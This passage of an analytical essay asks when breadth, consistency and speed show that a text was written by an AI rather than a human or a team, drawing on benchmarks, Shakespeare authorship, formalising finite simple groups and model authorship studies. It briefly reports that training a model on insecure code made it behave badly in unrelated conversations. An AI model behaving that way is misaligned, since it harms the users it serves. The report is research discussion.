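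Models have improved greatly on this test. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the best model, o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. These scores were low partly because the organisers had kept only questions that models of the time got wrong. In late November 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%. In August, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the 2,158 questions without images.

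Scores on Humanity's Last Exam depend on the testing rules. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, Scale's leaderboard focuses on models without tools such as web search, and people often confuse scores on the full test with those on the text-only part. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview, which may reflect such differences in rules. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

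If an anonymous answer sheet had 55.5% of the 2,158 text questions correct, or about 1,198, the score alone wouldn't prove that its author knew anything about subjects such as hummingbirds or Hebrew. *ReThinker* (2026) breaks the questions down by subject, with 976, or 45%, in mathematics and another 10% in computer science and AI. One person who answered every question in those two areas and missed all the others would score 55.6%.

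Somebody who got half of the 976 mathematics questions right, and 5% of the questions in other subjects, would score about 25%. That is still far beyond any likely mathematician, because the mathematics questions range over many branches and specialists in one branch often can't answer a hard question in another. To judge the author's breadth, one would want the score in each subject, because correct answers spread over forty unrelated subjects would rule out a single human much more firmly than the same number in two.

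The exam also measures specialist knowledge and judgement, not discovery. Its organisers banned open-ended questions and chose only questions with known answers. Phan and colleagues accept that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research independently.

### The expert who never took the test

The human score quoted for such tests can be one that no real person has achieved. An older test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021) and estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, although no expert had taken the whole test.

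The estimate combines results from different groups of people. Many questions came from real exams, and where results for those exams were available, the estimate uses the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where no results were available, it uses an educated guess. The "expert" is therefore a top medical candidate on the medical questions, a top law candidate on the law questions, and so on. Online workers with no special training, who did take the test, scored 34.5%.

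By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU. The benchmark's estimate of expert-level performance, 89.8%, is a composite of how well specialists would do in their own subjects. An AI said to have "reached expert level" on MMLU is being compared with this composite, and it could easily have outscored every living person before reaching 89.8%. The composite is a sensible comparison if the alternative to an AI author is a panel of specialists, but it is far too high a standard to expect of one human.

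*ReThinker* puts the average accuracy of human experts on *Humanity's Last Exam* above 90%. If that figure is right, it can only describe specialists answering questions in their own subjects, so it doesn't measure how one person would do on all 2,500 questions.

### Shakespeare's law and medicine

The best-known attempt to infer a hidden author from the breadth of knowledge in a body of work failed. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some readers have argued that William Shakespeare of Stratford, a glovemaker's son who never went to university, could not have written the plays that bear his name. They find in the plays a lawyer's command of the law, a physician's knowledge of medicine and a courtier's familiarity with life at court. Mark Twain, writing in 1909, emphasized that judges and barristers had admired the legal language. Many doubters have attributed the plays to Francis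 Bacon, a lawyer and statesman, or to the Earl of Oxford. Doubters argue that plenty of Elizabethans knew about law, medicine or the court, but that a provincial actor could hardly have known about all three.

Almost all Shakespeare scholars reject this. They point first to evidence outside the plays. Title pages, official records and other writers of the time all identify Shakespeare as the author, and no comparable evidence exists for anyone else. To outweigh that evidence, the contents of the plays would have to be enormously more likely if a rival wrote them than if Shakespeare did.

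Scholars also think the ratio is far from enormous. Elizabethans sued each other constantly, and their playwrights regularly used legal terms. In 1942, Paul Clarkson and Clyde Warren compared the language of property law across the drama of the period and found nothing exceptional in Shakespeare's use of it. Shakespeare also had access to the royal court, where his company regularly performed.

Much of Shakespeare's remaining learning came from books. In *Henry V*, the Archbishop of Canterbury gives a long speech on why an old French law, the Salic law, does not bar Henry from the French throne. With its dates, territories and disputed successions, the speech could pass for the work of a constitutional lawyer. Shakespeare took it almost phrase by phrase from Raphael Holinshed's *Chronicles*, a popular history, and copied its mistakes. Holinshed and the Archbishop both name Louis X instead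 of Louis IX, and both count 421 years between the years 426 and 805 instead of 379.

Shakespeare could be careless when he had no source for a detail, or a bad one. A clock strikes in *Julius Caesar*, more than a thousand years before striking clocks existed. In *The Winter's Tale* a ship lands on the coast of Bohemia, a landlocked country, because the romance he took the plot from had given it a coast.

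The doubters mistook correct vocabulary for specialist judgement, though most of the passages needed only the knowledge that a competent summary needs. They also underestimated how much a clever writer could borrow from a few good books. Suppose they thought a highly educated nobleman was 20 times as likely as Shakespeare to write what the plays contain on each of law, medicine and the court. Multiplied together, the three ratios give 8,000 to 1. If the true ratio is 1.5 for each, the product is about 3.4 to 1, and the evidence of the title pages easily outweighs it. The doubts began when admiration for Shakespeare was near its height, probably because readers who overrate a work look for an author to match.

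A predictor could make the same mistakes with the handbook. A chapter on heart surgery that reads well to a layperson may be a careful paraphrase of two textbooks. Copied errors, like the Archbishop's arithmetic, are a good sign of borrowing. Someone with real expertise can also correctly answer questions that the sources leave open, so it mattered that *Humanity's Last Exam* excluded questions people could look up.

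Even with the whole web to draw on, skilled people fall well short of experts in other fields. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Artificial Analysis reports a score of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from outside the field who could use the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25%. If the same rates held in ten unrelated fields, a specialist in one of them who answered one question from each field using the web could expect 3.7 correct answers, while ten specialists, each answering in their own field, could expect 6.5.

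## Consistency and scale beyond a coordinated team

A publisher who wanted the ten-chapter handbook would hire ten specialists, including a lawyer, a heart surgeon and a bridge engineer, rather than one polymath. To add an eleventh subject, the publisher would need only one more specialist, whereas a single author would need years of extra training. A team is therefore the natural human explanation for a broad document, and anyone who suspects that an AI wrote it has to weigh that hypothesis against a team.

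Suppose that a document with the handbook's opening is 100 times as likely to come from a team as from an AI. The AI again has a 0.5 chance of writing each chapter to an expert standard. Give the team 0.3, because editors sometimes hire the wrong specialist and busy specialists sometimes hand in hasty work. Each expert chapter then multiplies the odds in favour of an AI by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and nine fields bring the odds level:

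1/100 × (0.5/0.3)⁹ ≈ 1

The tenth chapter puts the AI ahead by only 1.7 to 1. The ten chapters multiply the odds by 165 against a team, compared with about 36,000 against a single human even after allowing for polymaths.

Even 165 is probably too high, because expert chapters are evidence that the team is well run, just as they were evidence that the author was a polymath. If half of all teams are well run and match the AI's 0.5, and the other half reach only 0.1, the total ratio can't exceed 2 and the odds stay below 1 to 50, however many fields the book covers. Breadth alone therefore can't rule out teams if a fair share of them can hire well in any subject.

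### Ten people with one voice

The handbook also reads like one writer's work, uses its terms consistently and doesn't contradict itself. If a team achieves this with probability 0.02 and an AI with probability 0.5, the odds that an AI wrote it rather than a team increase by a factor of 25, and about three fields are then enough for even odds.

That calculation assumes three authors find it as hard to agree as ten do. But three chapters form only 3 pairs that could conflict, while ten form 45. Suppose every pair has the same independent chance of agreeing, and that the figures of 0.02 and 0.5 apply to the full ten chapters. A team of three would then produce a seamless book 77% of the time, and the odds would become even between six and seven fields.

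| Expert fields | Breadth alone | Seamless, equally hard at any size | Seamless, harder with more chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 22 | 1.2 to 1 | 1 to 17 |
| 6 | 1 to 4.7 | 5.4 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 9 | even | 25 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 | 41 to 1 | 41 to 1 |

*Odds of an AI author to a team, on invented numbers, with the team's chance of an expert chapter fixed at 0.3.*

If half of all teams are well run, the odds after ten seamless chapters are still 2 to 1 in favour of the team. The case for an AI therefore depends mostly on the 0.02 figure, and the records of real collaborations give some idea of whether that figure is fair.

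### The enormous theorem

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, and their classification theorem lists them all. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

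Daniel Gorenstein, one of the leaders of the project to classify the finite simple groups, called it the "Thirty Years' War" and dated its start to a lecture in 1954. By the early 1980s most specialists thought they had finished. One of the last steps was to classify the quasithin groups, which Geoff Mason announced in about 1980 that he had done. Michael Aschbacher recounts in *Quasithin Groups* that Mason never published the work. A few colleagues received the manuscript slowly, section by section, and for years nobody realised that it was incomplete. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes of about 1,200 pages.

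Aschbacher described other problems with the proof in an article that year, excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. Mathematicians had found further gaps over two decades and fixed most of them quickly. The proof also relied on "well-known" results, some of which nobody had published.

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had foreseen some of this and planned a series of books to set out the whole proof in one place. They recruited Ronald Solomon in spring 1982. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report, Solomon counted seven published volumes out of an expected twelve and hoped to finish by 2023. Ten have now appeared. The series has so far taken 44 years, nearly as long as the 50 years from the 1954 lecture to the closing of the quasithin gap, although it also simplifies large parts of the proof.

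The science journalist 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the original papers differ in notation, definitions and unstated assumptions. A team led from Tsinghua University had an AI system translate some of them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic texts.

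In October 2026 the company Axiom finished translating the entire classification into Lean. Along the way it found many small slips, such as typographical errors and missing assumptions, and 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The flaw had survived for nearly 40 years, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

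Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. At that rate, a team's 500-page handbook would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. So human authors can avoid nearly all serious errors, at least in a field where experts check each other's work closely. The mathematicians did much worse at uniformity. They wrote over several decades, mostly for readers who could fill in the gaps, and few of them were trying to produce a single book.

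### Bourbaki

Since the 1930s, a changing group of mostly French mathematicians has published a treatise on the foundations of modern mathematics under the name Nicolas Bourbaki. The volumes are known for their uniform style and don't credit chapters to individuals.

The group achieved this by rewriting. One member drafted a chapter, the others read it aloud at a meeting and attacked it line by line, and then a different member wrote a new draft. They repeated this until everyone agreed to publish. Jean Dieudonné, a founding member, said that a volume typically took 8 to 12 years to go from first draft to bookshops.

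Even this treatment left some parts poorly connected. Bourbaki's volume on sets presented a formal theory of "structures" as a basis for the rest, but the historian Leo Corry has shown that the later volumes make almost no use of it.

Bourbaki is good evidence that a team can write with one voice, and that doing so is slow. Most of its members could understand, criticise and redraft most of the treatise. The handbook's contributors would lack that advantage, since a heart surgeon can't rewrite the chapter on volcanology.

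A specialist's absence matters most where two chapters use the same word in different senses. In English contract law, a warranty is a minor term, and breaking it entitles the other side only to damages. In marine insurance, a warranty is one of the strictest promises in the policy. An editor who noticed the conflict and made the chapters match would introduce an error into one of them. To avoid this, the editor has to know both areas of law or have the two authors discuss the term. Ten authors would need 45 such conversations, one for each pair.

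### Contradictions in Wikipedia

An encyclopaedia covers far more fields than a mathematical treatise, and in most cases no single author understands all of it. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often the English Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 facts at random from a copy made in November 2024, almost 24 years after the encyclopaedia began. An AI system searched the rest of Wikipedia for conflicting statements and flagged 44 facts. People checked these and confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true figure is likely to be higher, because the system could have missed some contradictions.

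In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were numerical, and 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term. One table dated the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, the year its first holder was born, but he received it in 1515.

Finding such conflicts takes a lot of work. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with the AI system, and half an hour on another article with whatever other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the system. Semnani and colleagues think people are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict, but struggle to find the page that contains the second one.

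Wikipedia is a poor model for a handbook with a paid editor, because most of its contributors never speak to each other and each fact could conflict with an enormous number of others. A ten-chapter book should have a much lower rate of contradictions, though its editor would face the same kind of search for them.

None of these three cases gives a probability to replace the 0.02. The Bourbaki case suggests that 0.02 is too low for a determined group with shared training and a decade to work, but it may be too high for ten strangers on an ordinary publishing schedule.

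### The seams between authors

Teams usually leave traces of their work. The writing style changes between chapters, or two authors define the same term, perhaps differently. One chapter may assume a degree in chemistry while the next explains what a cell is. The work may also include a list of contributors or a revision history that records who changed what.

Since 2016, a series of contests called PAN has challenged researchers to find changes of author within a document (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares neighbouring sentences and predicts whether the author changed between them. The researchers report F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and both missed changes and false alarms lower the score. On PAN's 2026 collection of amateur stories, the best version scored 1.00 on the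 easy texts, 0.72 on the medium ones and 0.77 on the hard ones. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers tuned the system's threshold on the same texts.

The perfect score on the easy texts is the least informative, because the topic in those texts changes when the author does, and a system can succeed without using style. The handbook also changes topic with every chapter, so a detector that relied on topic would find all nine boundaries whether one person wrote the book or ten did.

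On the medium and hard texts, which keep to one subject, the system had to rely much more on style, and it made many mistakes. But it had only a few sentences on each side of a possible change to work with, and a 15,000-word chapter gives far more evidence of its author's habits. However, Sung and colleagues point out that current test collections don't include documents whose authors were trying to write cohesively, as the handbook's authors would have been. It is therefore unclear how well anyone could detect the work of ten specialists after a good editor had revised it.

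Evidence from outside the text is often stronger than evidence within it. *Better Call Claude* (2025), a survey of how well language models detect changes of style, mentions an entrant that openly "hacked" the contest using clues from the web. For a reader of the handbook, a publisher's records would be better evidence of who wrote it than any analysis of sentence length. A list of contributors inside the book is weaker evidence, since an AI can write that too.

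A uniform voice has also become much easier to produce. Bourbaki needed years of argument, but ten specialists can now have an AI rewrite their chapters in one style in an afternoon. A team using an AI therefore explains a uniform voice almost as well as an AI working alone. It explains agreement about facts and definitions less well, unless the AI also checked those.

### A year's work overnight

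A team with enough talent to write the handbook may still not have enough time. Suppose a team has a 0.5 chance of finishing it within five years, a 1 in 20 chance within one year and a 1 in a million chance within a week. If an AI has a 0.9 chance in every case, meeting the deadline multiplies the odds in favour of an AI by 1.8, 18 and 900,000 respectively. The text could be identical in all three cases. Five years is also the example period for the max-human level, so the same book can fall within that level or far outside it depending on how long it took to write.

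Hubinger and colleagues observe that a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. This complicates their proposal that a user who fears a predictor will simulate powerful future AIs can limit the question to the next few weeks, when such AIs have had less time to appear. If the user also asks for something humans could hardly produce in a few weeks, such as a full solution to the alignment problem, the short deadline may make an AI author more likely overall.

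Hiring more people helps only up to a point. Ten authors can write ten chapters at once, but they have to wait until the chapters are written to reconcile them, and every additional author has to agree with all the others.

Recent work in mathematics shows how large the gap in speed between human teams and AI systems has become. 韩 reports that fifteen people took six years to translate the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major part of the classification of finite simple groups, into a form that a computer could check. The Tsinghua team's system translated that theorem and three others between January and August 2026. Axiom then covered the whole classification in 24 days, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of AI agents. The result contains 43.1 million lines of Lean and, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*,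 2.05 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like).

That is about 1.8 million lines a day. Even if a skilled person could write 1,000 checked lines a day, a generous estimate, matching this pace would take 1,800 people, all using compatible definitions from the start. An unaided human team could not have done this. But an AI did not do it alone either, since the project had human directors and a 15,000-page human proof to follow.

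The project's consistency is much weaker evidence about who wrote it than its speed is. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier definitions and results, so a human team that got the whole proof through Lean would have been just as consistent. The likelihood ratio for logical consistency is therefore close to 1.

Speed is evidence only if the reader knows when the work began. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026. OpenAI has since retracted three of them because of a sign error. A department of 100 mathematicians who each wrote two papers a year could have produced 722 in under four years and published them all on one day. Andrew Wiles similarly worked mostly in secret for about seven years before announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. To rule out a stockpile, a reader would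 need other evidence, such as papers that build on results only a few weeks old.

A predictor faces the same difficulty, because a document rarely records how long it took to write. The text might mention that morning's news, or the prompt might say that the author began on Monday. Without such clues, the predictor has to average over all the times the work could have taken, without discounting human projects that took years.

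### When AIs contradict themselves

The calculation gave an AI a 0.5 chance of writing a seamless handbook. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this was too high for many models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. An automated checker then looked for contradictions, such as a character with one name in the medical records and another on an identity card.

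OpenAI's GPT-5, with reasoning turned on, did best, at 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the worst of the general-purpose models had 3.4. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to a story's length. If that pattern held at the handbook's roughly 150,000 words, GPT-5 would average about 1.7 contradictions per book and have an 18% chance of producing none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would average nearly eight and would be very unlikely to produce none.

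If the AI's chance of producing a seamless handbook is 0.18 instead of 0.5, seamlessness multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 9 instead of 25. Under the simpler calculation that ignores the number of chapters, the handbook would then have to cover about five fields, instead of three, for an AI to be as likely as a team. Stories differ from reference books, and an extrapolation from 9,000 words to 150,000 could be much too high or much too low.

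The checker also misses many contradictions. It found 550 of the 1,000 that the researchers planted in 200 stories. Two professional novelists found only 171, but they were paid a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so they can't have read very carefully. Still, a reader's impression that a long book never contradicts itself is weak evidence that it doesn't. Someone who notices 17% of contradictions has about a 16% chance of finding none in a book that contains ten.

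Newer systems do better, especially when they keep notes. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write one scene at a time while maintaining a record of events, characters, relationships and unresolved plot threads. The system checks each new scene against the record and rewrites sentences that conflict with it. For stories with a target length of 3,000 words, this cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 1.07 contradictions per 10,000 words to 0.13. The checker found no contradictions in stories by GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, even without this help. Each of these results comes from only 20 stories, so a rate of zero could easily be luck.

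An ideal predictor would therefore compare different kinds of AI as possible authors of the handbook. Authorship by a bare model from 2025 would explain the handbook's consistency only moderately well, while authorship by a current one that keeps notes and repairs its mistakes would explain it much better.

If the book contains contradictions, their positions may help identify the author. In *Lost in Stories*, the two halves of a geographical contradiction were on average 31% of the story apart, as if the model had lost track of what it wrote much earlier. Specialists who each write one chapter are more likely to contradict one another than themselves, so a team's conflicts should mostly fall between chapters. A chapter on bridge design that gives the same bridge two lengths points to a forgetful author, human or AI. Conflicts only between chapters are consistent with a team, but also with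 an AI that wrote each chapter in a separate run without seeing the others.

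## What present models infer about authors

The calculations so far describe an ideal predictor, which weighs the possible authors and predicts the next words accordingly. A real model might be bad at either step. It might also do both well when asked but not combine them when continuing a document.

### Asking who wrote a text

The most direct evidence for the first step comes from Desai and colleagues. They pooled 37,575 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction, Wikipedia text and peer reviews of scientific papers. They ran ten models on all the documents and 72 models on a sample of 860.

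The researchers used a zero-shot prompt, one with no worked examples. They gave the model a single document, without web access, a list of candidate authors or samples of anyone's writing. The model had to judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas, since a person can write up a plot that an AI invented. For each judgement, it had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, name the deciding factor and estimate the AI's share from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a share of 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI.

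On the 36,427 documents that all ten models answered, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified the source of the prose (human or AI) 94–95% of the time and the source of the ideas 89–90% of the time. These figures give equal weight to the four combinations of human or AI prose and ideas, although one combination, AI ideas in human prose, has only 50 stories. The three models recognised the AI's ideas in 31 to 36 of those stories, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 49.

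Models very rarely mistook human prose for an AI's. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for one of 9,687 English documents. The strongest models made this judgement about 0.5% to 5% of recent news articles that a commercial detector had classed as human, though newer AIs may have written some of those. This ability is recent. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got both judgements right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for Claude Fable 5.2.

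Given texts by 34 models from 11 companies, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of the rest. It also correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Success at identifying authors depended heavily on the model's familiarity with them. The researchers asked each model to rate this familiarity from 0 to 3, given only the person's name. Claude Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Models have also had plenty of AI writing to learn from. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AIs produced 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026.

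Someone can recognise a familiar writer's habits without knowing how many subjects one person can master. But to infer from the handbook's breadth that an AI wrote it, a model would have to judge that no likely human author has that range, even if every page sounds human.

### The cues that models cite

The explanations give some idea of which cues the models use. Desai and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the cues in two models' explanations of 2,432 documents, which produced 132 features of ideas and 119 of prose. They compared some of these features with earlier research on AI writing. Hedged assertions pointed to AI prose, explicitly stated morals and generic advice to AI ideas, and precise factual and technical detail to human ideas.

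The six examples in that comparison don't include breadth or excessive competence. The cue about detail works against inferring an AI author from competence, because it would make a chapter on heart surgery full of exact, correct particulars look more human. However, two of the models did treat competence as a sign of one AI over another. When asked which company's model had written an opinion article, they associated accurate real-world detail with Claude.

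Breadth had little chance to affect the models' inferences in this corpus. The documents averaged 751 words, and a student essay or film review seldom covers ten professions. Models might use breadth if given a document that had it.

The cues that a model cites may also have little effect on its verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. At most four of Claude's verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. The dates did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, compared with 11 in a rerun. To find out whether breadth affects verdicts, researchers would need to vary it in the same way.

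There is some evidence that models use content as well as style. Desai and colleagues had an AI rewrite texts to disguise their authors' style while keeping the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on research papers fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. On private peer reviews, two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%, so style mattered much more there.

### From an answer to a continuation

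A model's answer about authorship depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question about some 5,500 documents, it attributed 22.9% of the human ideas to an AI. With the full prompt, it attributed 2.2%. The model and the texts were the same, so neither answer can be a simple readout of a fixed probability inside the model. A model that is only continuing a document gets no prompt to weigh the evidence about the author.

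Other experiments test the second step, from an author to the author's words. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit users and had it write two comments in each person's style. They then showed the model these comments and asked who wrote them. The model knew 166 of the people well and had identified them from their real comments. It named 74 of these from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 people whom it neither knew nor had identified from real comments. The knowledge that lets a model recognise a writer therefore seems to help it imitate that writer. But the researchers supplied the usernames, whereas a model continuing an anonymous document would have to infer who the author was.

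Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. Instead of a poem, the model produced a closing quotation mark and the technical settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and text. Although the prompt didn't ask where the line came from, the model had apparently treated it as text stored in such a file and continued the file.

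In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) measured a similar effect token by token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, wrote short texts in the voices of characters such as a pirate and a dragon. G. then fed these texts to the same model without naming the character, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. At first, these probabilities were much lower than when the prompt named the character, but they rose as the text went on. This is what we would expect if the model infers who is speaking and uses that to predict the next words. However, a pirate's voice is recognizable in almost every line, whereas the handbook's author would seem unusual only across chapters.

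### How fast the evidence accumulates

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples it takes to change a model's apparent character. Each example paired a question of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" with the answer a particular character would give, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model saw up to 128 examples before answering a new question. The character's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so the model could not match the character by always giving the same answer.

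They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the answers come from this character or that they don't. If N is the number of examples, their formula for the odds is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. Earlier research had found that the benefit of each further example shrinks as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example contribute an amount proportional to n^(−α). The total over N examples then grows roughly as N^(1−α). If α were 0, every example would add the same amount, as in the ideal formula for independent evidence.

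The probability of an answer in character is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

which traces an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, as the log odds rise. While the odds are heavily against the character, more examples barely change the answers. Around even odds, a few more can switch them, and after that the curve flattens again.

The researchers also tested the prior separately by steering the model, adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that pushed it towards the character. This moved the whole curve sideways, so the model needed fewer examples to switch, as expected if steering changes b but not the evidence.

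With four fitted numbers per character, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the probabilities measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at steering strengths the researchers had left out of the fitting. This doesn't test how well the formula predicts behavior with more examples than it was fitted to. The correlation was also 0.98 for a larger Llama model, which switched after only a few examples, and 0.97 and 0.98 for models from two other companies. The formula describes averages over many runs better than individual runs.

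Slow growth would make a great difference to a long conjunction. In the simplest version of the handbook calculation, the base-10 log odds of an AI author start at −3 and rise by 1 with each expert chapter. Suppose instead that they rise with the square root of the number of chapters, which corresponds to an invented α of 0.5:

log₁₀ odds = −3 + √N

The odds that the author is an AI are then about 1 to 19 after three chapters, rather than even as in the simple calculation. They become even at nine chapters and reach only 1.5 to 1 after ten, instead of 10 million to 1, which would take 100 chapters. The odds also shift more gradually, moving from 10 to 1 against an AI to 10 to 1 in favour between the fourth and sixteenth chapters, rather than between the second and fourth.

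Counting sentences instead of chapters would not change this if the chapters are equally long, because changing the unit only changes γ. As long as α is below 1, enough evidence will outweigh any prior. A model that discounts evidence this way would be slow to infer that the author is probably an AI, but it would do so if the document were long enough.

Such a discount may be justified. An ideal predictor also gives less weight to later chapters once it suspects a polymath, and 128 questions about one character surely overlap a good deal. A model would go wrong if it discounted chapters on unrelated subjects as much as chapters on ten knee operations. Bigelow and colleagues did not vary the overlap between their examples, so we can't tell from their results whether models make that distinction. They also studied only two hypotheses at a time, whereas there are at least three about who wrote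 the handbook: a single human, a team or an AI.

### Did I write this?

The theory of predictors applies most naturally to base models, which have only been pre-trained. Yet earlier studies that G. summarises found that some post-trained models, which have had further training (chat models, for example), could recognise their own writing, while base models couldn't. A companion paper by G. and Jack Lindsey reports the same difference in a related skill, recognising when the model itself is generating the current text.

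This seems to count against the idea that base models infer authors, but "Did you write this?" may be the wrong question for them because it presupposes a fixed "you". A base model continues one document as a nurse and the next as a novelist, so it has no stable author to compare a text with. It could still predict a nurse's next sentence very well. A better test would examine a base model's continuations rather than its answers about what it has written.

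G. examined how a chat model judges whether it wrote a text. The tests used one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles, written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either as its normal Assistant or as one of 22 characters. The Assistant's probability of claiming authorship was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human-written ones. The probability was about as high for summaries by its base model as for its own, so the Assistant seems to recognise text it could have written, not only text it did write.

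Predictability alone can't explain these answers. The model very easily predicts famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it correctly answers that it didn't write them. When the model played a distinctive character, such as a pirate, it tended to claim texts that were more predictable to that character than to the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the best three of the 23 references.

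G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood ratio, with the Assistant as the standard rival author. The evidence is a set of correlations in one model, and a rule based on them predicted the answers of characters left out of the fitting with a correlation of only 0.47. If this interpretation is right, the model could attribute the handbook to an AI because its even, expert voice on ten subjects is close to how the Assistant writes. An observer might wrongly think the handbook's breadth led to the attribution.

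Some results count against the idea that models have special knowledge of their own writing. Desai and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models recognised their own company's texts no better than those of the other two leading companies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed none of its company's texts to DeepSeek. Desai and colleagues also cite studies in which models failed to identify AI writing once researchers controlled for surface features of style.

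### When the Assistant does the writing

Most people use chat models, which developers train to reply as one character, the Assistant. Perhaps such a model answers as the Assistant regardless of what a document implies about its author. If so, the handbook's breadth would not change how the model answers.

When a user makes an ordinary request, such as asking a chatbot for ten expert chapters, the model has little left to infer about whether a human or an AI is writing, because the Assistant is an AI and describes itself as one. The open questions are which kind of AI character the model is predicting and whether the earlier chapters affect that.

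The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues suggests that present models could infer things about authors. On this view, the Assistant is one of many characters a language model learns in pre-training, and post-training gives the model a strong starting expectation about which character is speaking.

Part of the evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Someone who uses the old names is more likely to have lived then. In another case, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but it no longer implied a malicious or careless author.

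Researchers have found a direction in chat models' internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The same direction exists in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Steering a chat model's activity away from this direction can make it respond as if it were not an AI. Some emotional conversations cause a similar shift in activity without this intervention.

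Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some internal features appear only after post-training, though they made up under 1% in one study. They also acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding features that carry over from pre-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They expect that much heavier post-training could produce models that are less like predictors, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

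They also have to explain mistakes that a human character would be unlikely to make, such as insisting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these to a model trying and failing to portray a competent character. That may well be right, but the theory is difficult to refute because any strange behaviour can be explained this way.

Models usually write as the Assistant, but not always. In one chat, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only "{prompt}", a placeholder that programmers use in templates, and instead of replying, the model continued the Python script that the placeholder seemed to come from. The notebook about cats is a similar case outside a chat.

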